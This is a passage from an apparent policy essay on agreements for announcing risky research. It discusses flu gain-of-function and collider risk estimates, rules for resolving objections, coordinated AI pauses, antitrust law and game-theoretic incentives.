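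In April, Fouchier (2015) answered another critic, Lynn Klotz, in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*. He conceded that the factor of 10 needed more analysis, that some bird flu strains had no readily available vaccine, and that biosafety measures could not stop someone from deliberately removing a virus, but he still defended his conclusion. The exchange had taken four months and produced these useful concessions only after critics had replied to his first answer. An agreement that allows one objection and one answer would have ended the exchange before he made them.

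NIH also hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the research independently. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the firm put the yearly chance that an accident with such research in the United States would cause a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. If ten laboratories shared that risk equally, each would have a yearly chance between 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 10,000. These estimates are mostly lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, but at least 60,000 times higher than Fouchier's. Gryphon also judged deliberate misuse, which neither of the original calculations included, to be about as serious as accidents.

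### The chance that the argument is wrong

Lipsitch and Inglesby ended their reply with a more general criticism, which they took from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. To get the actual probability, we also have to consider the possibility that the argument is flawed:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

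Lipsitch and Inglesby did not put numbers on this, but it is easy to do. Take Fouchier's highest figure, 1 in 33 billion a year, and suppose that there is a 1% chance that his argument is badly wrong. If it is, suppose that the true risk is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, 1 in 10,000. Then:

0.99 × (1 in 33 billion) + 0.01 × (1 in 10,000) ≈ 1 in a million

That is about 33,000 times Fouchier's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Even a reader who is 99.9% sure of Fouchier's argument should put the risk at 1 in 10 million.

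Doubt has much less effect on a larger estimate. Someone who thinks that Lipsitch and Inglesby are as likely to be wrong as right, and that Fouchier is right if they are wrong, should only halve Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate. So an agreement can't treat two conflicting assessments in the same way, because the lower a risk estimate is, the more its value depends on the quality of the argument behind it.

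Careful arguments can still be wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 and 10 papers in 1,000 would be retracted if all journals got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes of theory, model and calculation. Their example of a bad model is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose designers expected a yield of at most 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left out the reactions of one kind of lithium. Fouchier's calculation may have a similar gap, because it covers accidents inside his laboratory but not someone carrying a virus out by mistake.

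The formula is hard to use because it requires the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that we often have very little idea what that is. A dissenting risk assessment helps by supplying a reasoned estimate. In the flu example, we would have had to guess this probability without the critics' figure of 1 in 10,000.

Ord and colleagues also suggest dividing the assessors into a blue team, which tries to estimate the risk objectively, and a red team, which tries to show that a risk exists. The teams then take turns criticising each other. In a notification agreement, the objectors already act as a red team, and they are probably better at it than people assigned to disagree.

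### Particle colliders

Physicists have had this argument about an even larger harm, the destruction of the Earth. In 1999 the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes atomic nuclei together at nearly the speed of light, was about to start up on Long Island. Critics feared that such a machine could make a small black hole that would swallow the planet, or a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that turns ordinary matter into more of itself. They also feared that empty space might not be in its most stable state, and that a collision could start a collapse that spreads at the speed of light.

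The physicists' main answer was that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* combined this evidence with theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets would not form. The LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) made a similar case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine near Geneva. CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, said that the natural collisions that had already happened on Earth were equivalent to about 100,000 LHC research programmes.

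The cosmic-ray argument had two flaws. First, whatever a cosmic ray creates usually flies off at great speed, whereas a collider can create something slow enough to stay inside the Earth. For strangelets, physicists therefore looked at collisions in open space, whose products would end up in new stars. Second, anyone who asks whether the Earth has survived must be living on a planet that has, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. This flaw went uncorrected for longer, until Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed it out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. After correcting for it, they put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year. The original conclusion held, but experts had relied on a much-studied safety argument without noticing the second flaw.

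Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that the LHC was safe, each a backup for the one before. Theory predicts that tiny black holes evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would have trapped charged black holes made by cosmic rays long ago. If both of these arguments failed, dense stars would have captured black holes made by cosmic rays, and any that grew fast enough to threaten us would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Combining arguments this way can greatly reduce the chance of error. If three arguments each have a 1% chance of failing and fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But if they share a theory, one mistake may invalidate them all.

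*On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (Plaga, August 2008) described a kind of black hole to which this reasoning would not apply. It would draw in nearby matter and give off harmful radiation, but astronomers would not have noticed its effects on stars. Plaga said that Giddings and Mangano had made different assumptions from his about what small black holes are like, but he didn't claim that they had miscalculated. He also proposed precautions for running the collider. A reply published the same month, *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008), argued that his scenario was inconsistent.

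Plaga's objection was better than most because he described a mechanism, identified the assumption he disputed and suggested a practical step. Members of an agreement should ask objectors for all three, because the notifier can sometimes take an easy precaution without anyone settling who is right.

Ord and colleagues were not satisfied with the LHC report. If a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people and we accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of disaster must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified so low a number.

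This shows that the report was incomplete, but not that the collider was dangerous. Imagining how a safety argument could fail does not refute it, and the same standard applies to the LHC. The cosmic-ray argument deserves more trust than Fouchier's calculation, although both end in tiny numbers, because it is based on what has happened in a vast number of natural collisions, while his depends on how well a series of precautions will work. Laboratory workers are also known to get infected, which is the first step in his critics' scenario, whereas nobody has ever seen a strangelet.

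### Who has to prove what

One objection to Ord and colleagues' method is that it would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment and AI, discusses a related objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities of huge harms matter, anyone can stop a project by claiming a big enough harm. According to the essay, this hardly applies to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

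An agreement can divide the burden of proof between the objector and the notifier. The objector has to describe a plausible way for the project to cause harm. Once the objector has done that, the notifier has to show that the risk is acceptable, because the notifier has most of the information and chose to create the risk.

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, support a demanding version of the second part. They rely on the Nuremberg Code, the principles for medical research on humans that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. They read it as allowing an experiment that endangers life only if its benefits are large enough to offset the risk and cannot be obtained more safely. Lipsitch and Inglesby likewise compare work on engineered flu viruses with other uses of the same money, such as vaccine research. Casadevall,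 Howard and Imperiale (2014), in *Reply to “Can limited scientific value of potential pandemic pathogen experiments”*, object that the money isn't fixed, because public fear of pandemic flu might bring in enough for both. They may be right, but more money would not make the riskier experiment safer, so the notifier should still have to explain what only that experiment can show.

Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. This limit often matters more than the exact estimates, because two assessments lead to different decisions only if the limit lies between them. Suppose Fernhill had kept its estimate of 1 in 500 and Kestrel had said 1 in 20. If the members' limit for such a project were 1 in 1,000, Fernhill would have to change its plan even by its own estimate. If the limit were 1 in 10, Fernhill could start even if Kestrel were right. Members should set the limit before they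 know whose project it will affect.

Specialists have no special authority to decide how much risk to accept. In an ethical analysis that NIH commissioned, Selgelid (2016) argues that decisions about gain-of-function research should reflect the public's values and willingness to take risks as far as possible. Members could ask a panel of ordinary citizens to propose the limit, and leave specialists to judge whether a project exceeds it.

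### Rules for ending the dispute

Twenty-two virologists came close to giving proper notice in 2013, when they wrote to *Science* and *Nature* to announce their interest in making H7N9, another deadly bird flu, spread through the air between mammals. Klotz and Sylvester (2014) objected in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*. The plan and the objections were both public, but, as Klotz and Sylvester pointed out, no international rules existed for deciding whether such a project should go ahead.

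An agreement could choose among at least six rules.

| Rule | Who has to persuade whom | How rivals or permanent opponents can abuse it | How the notifier can abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and proceed | The objector, the notifier | Sending endless questions | Answering everything and changing nothing |
| Delay | Nobody, once time runs out | Objecting to every notice | Waiting without reconsidering |
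| Average the estimates | Each assessor, the others | Reporting an extreme risk | Reporting an absurdly low risk |
| Majority vote | Each side, the undecided | Voting as a bloc | Recruiting friendly members |
| Independent arbiter | The notifier, the arbiter | Sending every case to the arbiter | Influencing who the arbiter is |
| Veto | The notifier, everyone | Refusing whatever the answer | Disguising the project to avoid a notice |

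"Answer and proceed" is the easiest rule to accept and the weakest. Under it, Fouchier could have sent his calculation and started work the same day. The rule is much more useful if the objector gets a second reply and the notifier has to give a number and a source for each factor, as in the table on flu. An independent reader could then list the factors for which the notifier has no data. This would not stop the project, but it would make it hard to hide that a factor of 100 had no evidence behind it.

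A delay is useful only if someone uses it to learn something. When influenza researchers paused their work in 2012, they had no agreed test for ending the pause. In the later dispute over the risk, both sides wanted better figures on how well safety measures work, and Lipsitch and Inglesby asked the CDC to publish its accident reports by biosafety level. Collecting this information could have been the purpose of a better delay. An objector who asks for a delay should name the missing fact and say which result would end the objection. Someone who opposes a project under any circumstances won't be able to do this, and should get a written answer but no delay.

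When risk estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, their average depends heavily on which kind of average is used. The ordinary average of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 33 billion is about 1 in 20,000. The geometric average, which multiplies the two and takes the square root, is about 1 in 18 million. Members who had agreed only to "take the average" would still have to resolve this 900-fold difference.

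A single extreme estimate can also distort either kind of average. If four assessors say 1 in 1,000 and a rival says 50%, the ordinary average rises to about 10%. The geometric average is more easily distorted by very low estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10^-40 for a black hole disaster at the LHC. If one assessor gave 10^-40 and the other four said 1 in 1,000, the geometric average would be about 1 in 25 billion. The median, or middle estimate, would stay at 1 in 1,000 in both cases, so it is safer to use when assessors may have something to gain.

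A majority vote also limits the influence of a single extreme assessor, but it doesn't account for how strongly members disagree. Three members who think a project slightly worthwhile would defeat two who expect a serious chance of catastrophe. In a small group of competitors, two rivals and one member who always objects may be enough to block every project. Members could lower this risk by voting only on whether the danger exceeds the agreed limit, not on whether they like the project.

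It is hard to find an independent arbiter for conflicting risk assessments. The president of CERN's council asked the laboratory's own policy committee for an independent opinion on the LHC safety documents. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* lists a panel of five, all of them physicists. They were eminent and may well have been right, but according to Physics World, the five people who wrote the safety report worked at CERN. Ord and colleagues thought that the question needed people from outside theoretical physics. The critics Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho took the dispute to a court in Hawaii, where a judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without considering the physics.

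Gryphon's assessment of flu research is a better model, because the firm did not run the experiments. But NIH, which paid the firm, also funds such research, and the wider review lasted from 2014 until early 2017. An agreement should therefore appoint its arbiters before any dispute, pay them from a common fund and give them a deadline. Three would be enough, with at least one from outside the field. Arbiters cannot make up for missing data, however, and *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017), an article by two Gryphon staff members, calls for more basic research on biosafety.

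A veto prevents a notifier from ignoring objections, but it also lets a single member who won't be satisfied block any project. In the earlier model, vetoes blocked a large share of good projects even when everyone was honest. A veto might be acceptable for a very short list of projects that nearly everyone already opposes, such as building a mirror bacterium. Blocking any other project could require two objectors, at least one of whom doesn't compete with the notifier.

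These rules work best in sequence. The two sides first exchange two rounds of written argument and identify the factors behind their disagreement. If one of these can be tested cheaply, the notifier waits for the test. If the estimates still fall on opposite sides of the limit, three arbiters each give an estimate within 30 days, and the members use the median. The agreement could make the result binding or leave the final decision to the notifier, who would have to explain any disagreement to all members. To prevent either side from winning by delaying the arbiters, the agreement should also say what happens if they miss their deadline. A reversible project should go ahead, while an irreversible one should wait for a single fixed extension.

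### Stopping together

A developer that agrees to wait may lose its lead to a rival that doesn't. To address this in AI, Jonas Schuett and Jide Alaga have proposed coordinated pausing, in which developers all pause when one developer's model fails a safety evaluation. Rivals can't use the pause to overtake, so they have less to gain from objecting just to slow a competitor, and the developer whose model failed has less reason to hide the result.

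The rule also replaces some arguments with a test that everyone accepted beforehand. This suits Fernhill's project, since Fernhill had already promised to test its model a quarter of the way through training. The rule can't settle a dispute before training begins, because there is no model to test yet, so members would still need the other rules for that.

Stopping every developer whenever one model fails a test has the same problem as vetoes, because the outcome depends on the most pessimistic test. Suppose six developers each test a safe model, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a danger. The chance of at least one false alarm is 26%. If a second, independent test with the same error rate had to confirm each failure, that chance would fall to about 1.5%. But the second test would also miss some real dangers, so the developer whose model failed should stop at once, and the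 others should stop only after confirmation.

A company that is behind might still welcome a pause that hurts the leader more, and all six companies would have a reason to choose tests that their models are likely to pass. Outside evaluators should therefore design the tests and decide when the developers may restart. The pause should cover only work that could produce the same dangerous ability, because a company that had to halt its whole business would have a strong reason to dispute the result. Even a narrow pause is an agreement among competitors to hold back their products, which may be illegal whatever the reason for it.

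## Keeping the agreement within competition law

Fernhill started training 25 days late because Kestrel objected. If both companies sell enzymes to recyclers, a hostile lawyer could describe this as two competitors using a private agreement to keep a product off the market. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) forbids some agreements of this kind even when everyone who signed them meant well.

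A notice can cause legal trouble even before anyone objects to it, because launch dates, capabilities and costs are competitively sensitive. A company that knows its rival won't release a new model before summer has less reason to cut its prices in the spring, so customers can lose out even if the two companies never agreed on anything. But critics need some of the same information to judge a plan.

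### What American courts condemn and what they weigh

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines how US law would treat cooperation between AI companies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output are usually illegal per se, which means the court won't consider the reasons for them. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, asking whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

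An exchange of information normally falls under the rule of reason, but it can be illegal even if it doesn't lead to explicit price-fixing. The Justice Department takes this view, according to ProMarket, a publication on competition policy. The risk is greatest when an industry has few companies and they discuss future plans, which fairly describes frontier developers exchanging notices.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. About a week after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they claim the companies illegally coordinated a slowdown, making subscriptions less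 valuable. The claim may well fail, because endorsing an idea in public is very different from signing a contract, but the companies still have to pay lawyers to answer it.

Safety may not be much of a defence under competition law. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) cites a 1978 Supreme Court case about an engineering association that banned competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies because the worst harms would fall on people who never bought anything from them.

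A better defence is that the delay is a necessary part of a legitimate joint activity. Courts then apply the rule of reason under the ancillary restraints doctrine. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks this doctrine protects agreements that prevent catastrophes. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies hurt their case by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety procedures and treated any delay as a side effect. This advice suits a notification agreement, because its members would be reviewing risks together, but it won't protect one that exists mainly to hold back products.

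### Telling a government

Notifying a government carries the least risk, because members don't have to learn one another's plans or limit what they produce. Even the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune.

Some of this reporting may become compulsory. Anthropic has pitched Congress a draft bill that would require outside evaluators to report certain imminent dangers to the Commerce Department within 72 hours (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). These reports would warn the government about a dangerous model, but they would not give rivals a chance to comment on a plan.

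Officials' knowledge of an agreement among members doesn't by itself make it legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval gave no immunity to oil companies that had worked together to raise petrol prices. The same would presumably apply to a deal that companies made at one of the meetings under the White House accord, even if the president favoured it.

### Telling rivals through an intermediary

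ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from a technology policy think tank in Washington, describes exchanges as safer when the information is routine rather than strategic, old rather than current, and combined rather than specific to one company. A notice of a planned project is strategic, current and specific to one company, so it is riskier on all three counts. ITIF also wants the authorities to restore a 1996 safety zone for health care, which covered surveys that a third party ran using data at least three months old from at least five providers. Under such a rule, AI companies could publish the average start date of five training runs, but critics could not use that average to object to a particular project.

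An intermediary that already keeps hazardous methods confidential could also hold back commercial facts. Fernhill's notice might change as follows.

| Fernhill's notice | What a competitor could learn | What the intermediary could send instead |
|---|---|---|
| Training will start no earlier than 1 April | Roughly when new enzymes could reach customers | Only the date by which replies are due |
| The run needs 3 × 10^23 operations, and adapting an existing model would need a tenth of that | Part of Fernhill's costs | That the run passes the agreed threshold |
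| Customers will receive enzyme designs | Fernhill's product strategy | That Fernhill will not release the model itself |
| The chance of substantial help to someone designing a harmful protein is 1 in 500 | Very little | The same estimate, with its reasons |
| An outside evaluator will test the model halfway through | Very little | The same test and stopping point |

Kestrel could still have made its objection about the timing of the test and what the model could infer from harmless proteins. But it couldn't have judged whether the existing model would be good enough, because that depends on the cost comparison. A university biochemist who doesn't sell enzymes could read the comparison and make that judgment instead.

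Members should also restrict who reads the notices. A safety specialist with no say over prices or launches is a better recipient than a chief executive. A log of what each reader received would help in a later investigation.

An exchange of secrets between competitors can be illegal even if it goes through an intermediary. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Britain's competition authority began investigating hotel chains suspected of sharing information through a common data provider. In two American cases about pricing software, the appeals courts focused on whether the software pooled competitors' private information.

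Excluding a rival can also create a legal problem. ProMarket argues that Project Glasswing, a group that uses an Anthropic model to find security flaws, may break the law by denying outsiders critical information. The members of a notification agreement should therefore publish their membership criteria and admit anyone who meets them.

### Agreeing to wait when a rival objects

A promise to wait is the riskiest clause because a court could treat it as a restriction of output. Felstead compares four versions of coordinated pausing. A company that pauses on its own is fairly safe because it hasn't agreed to anything. Companies that sign a contract to pause together risk per se condemnation. If each company instead signs separately with the same auditor, whose tests decide when they pause, they can argue more strongly that the rule of reason applies, although one company's failed test would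 still hold back another company's product. If a law requires the pause, companies can obey it without violating antitrust law.

Fernhill's standstill is milder than a joint pause, because only Fernhill stops and the wait has a fixed limit. It still raises a competition concern because Kestrel, a rival, can trigger it. Letting rivals vote on or veto a project would raise a greater one. In his article on pausing, Felstead also points out that the commitments, notices and checks that make a pause effective help to prove that competitors had an agreement.

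Companies have misused safety procedures against competitors. In 1971 Hydrolevel was winning customers for a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive at the leading manufacturer was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' rules for such devices. He helped draft a question to the society, and the subcommittee's chairman wrote an answer implying that Hydrolevel's design was unsafe. The leading manufacturer then used the answer to discourage customers from buying the device. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable for what its volunteers had done. An intermediary that lets a notifier's competitors decide that notifier's case could face similar liability.

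A safer clause would let rivals object, but only arbiters who don't compete with the notifier could order a delay. The delay would have to be short and based on a stated danger, and the notifier would keep the final decision. The agreement would still affect output, but its members could explain why each part was necessary.

Members could lower the risk further by promising only to read and answer objections, with each deciding for itself how long to wait. Anthropic's planned 14-day wait after training a much more capable model is one such decision. But if five companies announced identical waiting periods after a private meeting, they would struggle to convince a court that they had decided independently.

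### Protections and their limits

The main US statute on joint research is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. It requires courts to judge contractual research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses if the ventures notify the authorities. The Act covers the exchange and analysis of research information, so it would probably cover much of what members put in a notice. But it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product, and exchanges of information about costs or sales that the venture doesn't reasonably need.

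Felstead therefore proposes an amendment allowing pauses that respond to a specific danger. The process for agreeing on a pause would have to be transparent, time-limited and open to review. Holland & Knight also says in *AI Pacing Agreements* that existing statutes give only partial protection.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further, exempting companies from antitrust law when they exchange information to prevent or investigate cyberattacks. A warning that a planned model might break into computer systems could qualify, but Kestrel's warning about toxins would not. Congress originally set the act to expire in September 2025, so a drafter would need to check that an extension is in force before relying on it.

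The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for exchanging "information or assistance" about the risks of frontier models. Felstead thinks it has considerable merit. The exemption would probably protect notices and replies, but it might not protect the riskiest clause, a promise to delay a project, because such a promise is neither information nor assistance.

Members could also send the draft agreement to the Justice Department for a business review. The department can reply that it doesn't currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. Felstead suggests that fear of a non-committal answer may be one reason AI companies haven't requested a review. A favourable reply states only the department's present intention and doesn't stop customers or state governments from suing. Requesting a review is still sensible, because members would get the department's reaction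 to the actual clauses before relying on them.

Another possibility is Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which allows companies to make voluntary agreements for national defence with the president's approval. Companies acting under such an agreement may have a defence against antitrust claims. That defence could cover waiting to start a project as well as discussing it, but an administration would have to be willing to sponsor the agreement.

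The clearest protection would be a law requiring developers to wait, perhaps for the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed in November, because members would then not have to promise one another any delay.

### What the American authorities say now

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on competitor collaboration in December 2024. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the agencies considered the guidelines outdated. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies took comments on a replacement from February to May 2026 but had issued nothing by July, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. In mid-November, antitrust experts were still calling for guidance in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

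Restoring the old guidelines would not help frontier developers much. The guidelines' safety zones, which date from 2000, covered groups with at most 20% of a market, or research ventures with at least three independent rivals. An agreement that included most of the leading AI companies would probably fail both tests. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked for a new safe harbour for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

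In their statements since then, the authorities have been more supportive of sharing safety information than of a general exemption. On 15 September, Ferguson said people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that this was his personal opinion.

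Two days later Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the administration was considering whether to update its 2014 guidance on cybersecurity to cover threats from AI. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern but said none had asked (Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). The 2014 guidance reassures companies about exchanging technical details of threats, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that release dates, training investment and the pace of development are closer to what competition law protects.

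### A real deterrent or a convenient excuse

Felstead mainly worries that companies avoid even lawful cooperation because they don't know how the authorities will react. He suggests this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. That is possible, but neither company would want to hand an unreleased model to its main rival even if there were no legal risk. There is also some evidence that legal concerns haven't stopped the companies from talking. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said in September that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't need a waiver for those talks.

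Amodei had asked for only a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations. But by October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and David Sacks calls it a pretext for a cartel. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objects to a few large companies writing the rules under a waiver. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, says legitimate safety work doesn't need an exemption because the law already allows it.

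Both sides are partly right, because they are often discussing different clauses. Fear of antitrust law is a poor excuse for not telling a government about a project or for refusing to discuss a specific hazard through an intermediary, but it is a much better reason not to promise to stop when a competitor objects. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed a formal exemption but favoured guidance, including advance opinions on particular proposals. A company that says the law prevents it from joining a notification agreement should be willing to ask for an advance opinion.

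### Europe and the life sciences

European Union competition law covers informal coordination as well as formal agreements. Mayer Brown reports that the European Commission, which enforces it, can pursue companies for exchanging information without proving that they had an agreement. EU courts also presume that a company takes a competitor's plans into account after learning them, so receiving a notice can be risky as well as sending one. A restriction can still be legal if its benefits are large enough, consumers get a fair share of them, the restriction is indispensable and enough competition remains. In 2021 the Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars because, after working together on technology for cleaning exhaust fumes, they agreed not to do better than the law required. But it accepted their common design for the filler neck of the cleaning-fluid tanks. A notification agreement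 should therefore set a minimum standard of safety and leave members free to exceed it.

Competition law is usually less of a concern for academic biologists. When two university laboratories postpone an experiment, they are mostly delaying a paper, which is hard to describe as a restraint of trade. The risk is greater if they are developing something to sell or license, and biotechnology companies face the same problem as AI companies. In the horsepox case, Evans worked at a university, but Tonix hoped to sell a vaccine. If an agreement had let another vaccine company delay the project by objecting, that agreement would have needed the same safeguards as Fernhill's.

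## Giving members reasons to comply and detecting breaches

Even a lawful agreement will fail if its members do better by not announcing their projects. The member that sends a notice bears most of the burden, while much of the benefit goes to those who read it.

| Party | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| The notifier | A chance to fix the plan cheaply, others to share the blame if it goes wrong, and better standing with regulators and the public | Some of its lead over rivals, time, a written record that opponents could use in court, and critics with time to organise |
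| Members who receive the notice | Early warning, a say in the plan, and less duplicated work | Staff time, and some responsibility if they say nothing |
| People the project could harm | A safer project and time to prepare | A delay to its benefits, if the project was a good one |

The balance between the benefits and risks of announcing a project varies. Paul Berg lost little by listening to an objection, but most gene drive researchers feared being scooped, and the SCoPEx team never got to fly its balloon. Members also face more legal risk the more frank they are. Fernhill's estimate of 1 in 500, for example, would be useful evidence for anyone who later sued over a harmful protein.

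### When announcing pays

Suppose Fernhill and Kestrel each plan a risky project, and each would earn 2 points if neither notified the other. Receiving a notice adds 3 points, because the recipient can prepare and object to anything that would harm it. Sending one subtracts 1 point, which is the sender's losses minus the value of a better design. Fernhill's points come first in each cell.

| | Kestrel announces | Kestrel stays silent |
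|---|---|---|
| **Fernhill announces** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Fernhill stays silent** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both companies prefer 4 points to 2, but each earns one more point by staying silent, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applies the term to AI companies in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

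*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the comparison, arguing that racing may not be in the racer's own interest because it raises the risk of catastrophe and makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, the numbers in the table are wrong, and the companies mainly need to realise that racing is not in their interest.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a general condition. Call the four payoffs *a* if both cooperate, *b* if only I do, *c* if only the other does, and *d* if neither does. If I think the other will cooperate with probability *p*, I should cooperate when:

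*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

In the table above, this never holds, because announcing always earns one point less. But suppose two companies that both announce also share safety techniques worth 2 points to each. Mutual notice is then worth 6, and announcing is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. A company that expects the other to stay silent still does better by staying silent too, so the bonus makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

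Askell and colleagues conclude that five things make cooperation more likely: trust, a larger gain from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from being let down, a smaller gain from letting others down, and a worse result if everyone defects. An agreement can influence most of these. For example, sealed plans reduce the loss from being let down because the notifier can prove it had the idea first. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact that increases the gain from cooperating, in which the competitor that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries with it.

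Members also have a reason to comply if they expect to deal with each other again, even without a bonus. Suppose Kestrel would stop sending notices for good if it discovered that Fernhill had hidden a project. Fernhill gains 1 point by hiding one, but if Kestrel finds out, Fernhill loses 2 points on every later project. Fernhill therefore has nothing to gain by hiding a project if the chance of discovery, multiplied by the expected number of later projects, is at least one half. With four more projects to come, a 12.5% chance of discovery is enough, but with only one more, the chance has to be at least 50%.

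A company that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead has little reason to care whether rivals keep sending it notices. Honesty would not be in its interest even if a breach were certain to be discovered. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid AI progress would bring companies closer to this situation.

### When notice speeds up a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how information about rivals can make everyone less safe, whereas the discussion so far has treated a rival's notice as always useful to receive.

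In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster, which is worth nothing to anyone. The teams have a level of enmity, *e*. At 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

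If two teams know each other's skill, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If it were more careful, the other team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. A team that knows only its own skill chooses more safety the more skilled it is, because a skilled team will probably win anyway.

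Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| Rivals | Teams know nothing about skill | Each knows its own skill | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter, with a moderate range of skill (*e* = 1, µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Bitter, with a wide range of skill (*e* = 1, µ = 4) | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Milder, with a narrow range of skill (*e* = 0.5, µ = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

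Complete ignorance of ability is safest, but companies usually know something about their own, and no agreement can change that. A notice that reveals a company's ability moves its readers from the third column to the fourth, which means more danger among bitter rivals and less among milder ones.

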